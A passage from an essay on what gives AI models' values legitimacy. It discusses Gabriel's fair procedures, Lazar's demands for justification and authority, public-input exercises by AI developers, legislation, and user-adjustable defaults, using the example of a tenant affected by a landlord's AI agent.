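If being able to opt out cannot justify a model's values to people like Nadia, something else has to. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, looks to fair procedures. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements. They should not try to discover the true morality and install it, because people with other beliefs would reasonably object. He discussed three possible sources: values that are already widely shared, such as human rights; principles that people would choose behind a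 "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society; and votes or deliberation that combine people's actual views. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI systems must be justifiable to those they affect. That includes Nadia, which is an advantage over the market argument.

Some evidence suggests that such procedures can work. Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in which about 2,500 people chose how an AI assistant should help members of a group harvest trees. Those who did not know whether they would start in a rich or a poor part of the forest more often chose to help the worst-off, and were more likely to stand by their choice once they found out.

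The main objection is that people disagree about procedures as well as values. A devout person may reject a veil of ignorance because it requires setting aside their faith, and a small minority has little reason to trust a vote. A company that works out which principles everyone would accept also hasn't obtained their actual agreement. The principles may be good, but in Simmons's terms the company has justified them without gaining any right to apply them.

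The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Power and AI* that anyone who uses AI to exercise power over others has to justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they are the right people to do so. Good values can justify only what they use it for. The second requirement concerns procedure, such as whether there are consistent rules and a way to contest decisions. The third concerns authority, which in a democracy should come from the people subject to the power. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar adds that the community must be able to see for itself that these standards are met, so those in power owe it explanations.

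Published value documents explain an AI model's values fairly well but have a weak claim to authority. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, observes in a commentary that AI constitutions do not come from a democratic process and that no independent body settles disputes over what they mean. If Nadia thinks the landlord's agent has broken its developer's own principles, she can complain only to the developer.

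One objection to Lazar is that liberal societies allow a great deal of influence without authorisation. Nobody elects newspaper editors or novelists, and requiring the public to authorise what a chatbot may say about politics would come close to licensing speech. The objection is convincing for a chatbot whose answers the user can ignore, but much weaker for an agent that settles deposits or sorts benefit claims, because the people affected cannot ignore the result. Lazar's demand for authority therefore seems to fit models that act on people better than models that only talk to them.

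### Public input, legislation and user settings

Developers have tried to give their models' values some authority by consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained a small research model on the resulting principles. The model was less biased than a comparison model on nine social characteristics and about as good at language and mathematics. The trial had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. On releasing Claude 3 in 2024, the company said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with similar methods.

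The later exercises have more influence on the actual documents. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers and compared their views with the Model Spec. They mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not, as the release notes for the September 2025 update show. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a much larger survey, in which 81,000 people in 159 countries said what they wanted from AI. All of them were Claude users, so the survey could not show what people want from a model that someone else uses on them.

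Public input is weak because the company decides whom to ask, what to ask and which answers to adopt. Consulting a thousand people is useful, but they have not authorised anything if the developer can reject their advice. Developers could go further by promising in advance to adopt the result within stated limits, or to explain publicly each time they reject a proposal.

Legislation has the authority that consultation lacks. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports a public argument in November 2026 over whether people should ever hand decisions to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted AI to stay subject to democratic processes, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected a gradual handover. A law binds every developer, so none loses customers by complying, and it can protect people who never chose a model. For example,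 the EU's AI Act prohibits AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, regardless of who chose the system.

A government that regulates the values of AI models may impose its own views. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and elected governments can be tempted to define neutrality in their own favour. A national law also has limited authority over a model that people use everywhere, because American voters cannot speak for users in Kenya. Legislators can reduce the risk of imposing their views by regulating procedure and particular harms instead of opinions. They could require developers to publish their value documents and every change to them, and to give people like Nadia somewhere independent to complain. Legislators would still have to decide which harms count. People would still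 disagree about that, but they could vote on it.

Some disagreements do not need a common answer, because developers can leave them to each user. If users can change a default, one person can have a blunt assistant and another a gentle one without imposing on each other. This works well for tone, and for many opinions that stay within one person's conversation. But the developer limits what users can change, as the users who wanted a companion found. Most people also never change a default, so they live with the developer's choice.

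The main objection is that more control for users can mean less protection for everyone else. If a landlord could tell the agent to ignore the interests of the tenant, Nadia, it would follow the landlord's values and leave her worse off. A reasonable rule would give users wide control over what a model says to them and much less over what it does to others. Developers cannot always tell the two apart, because a firmly worded letter is a private answer to the landlord until the landlord sends it to Nadia.
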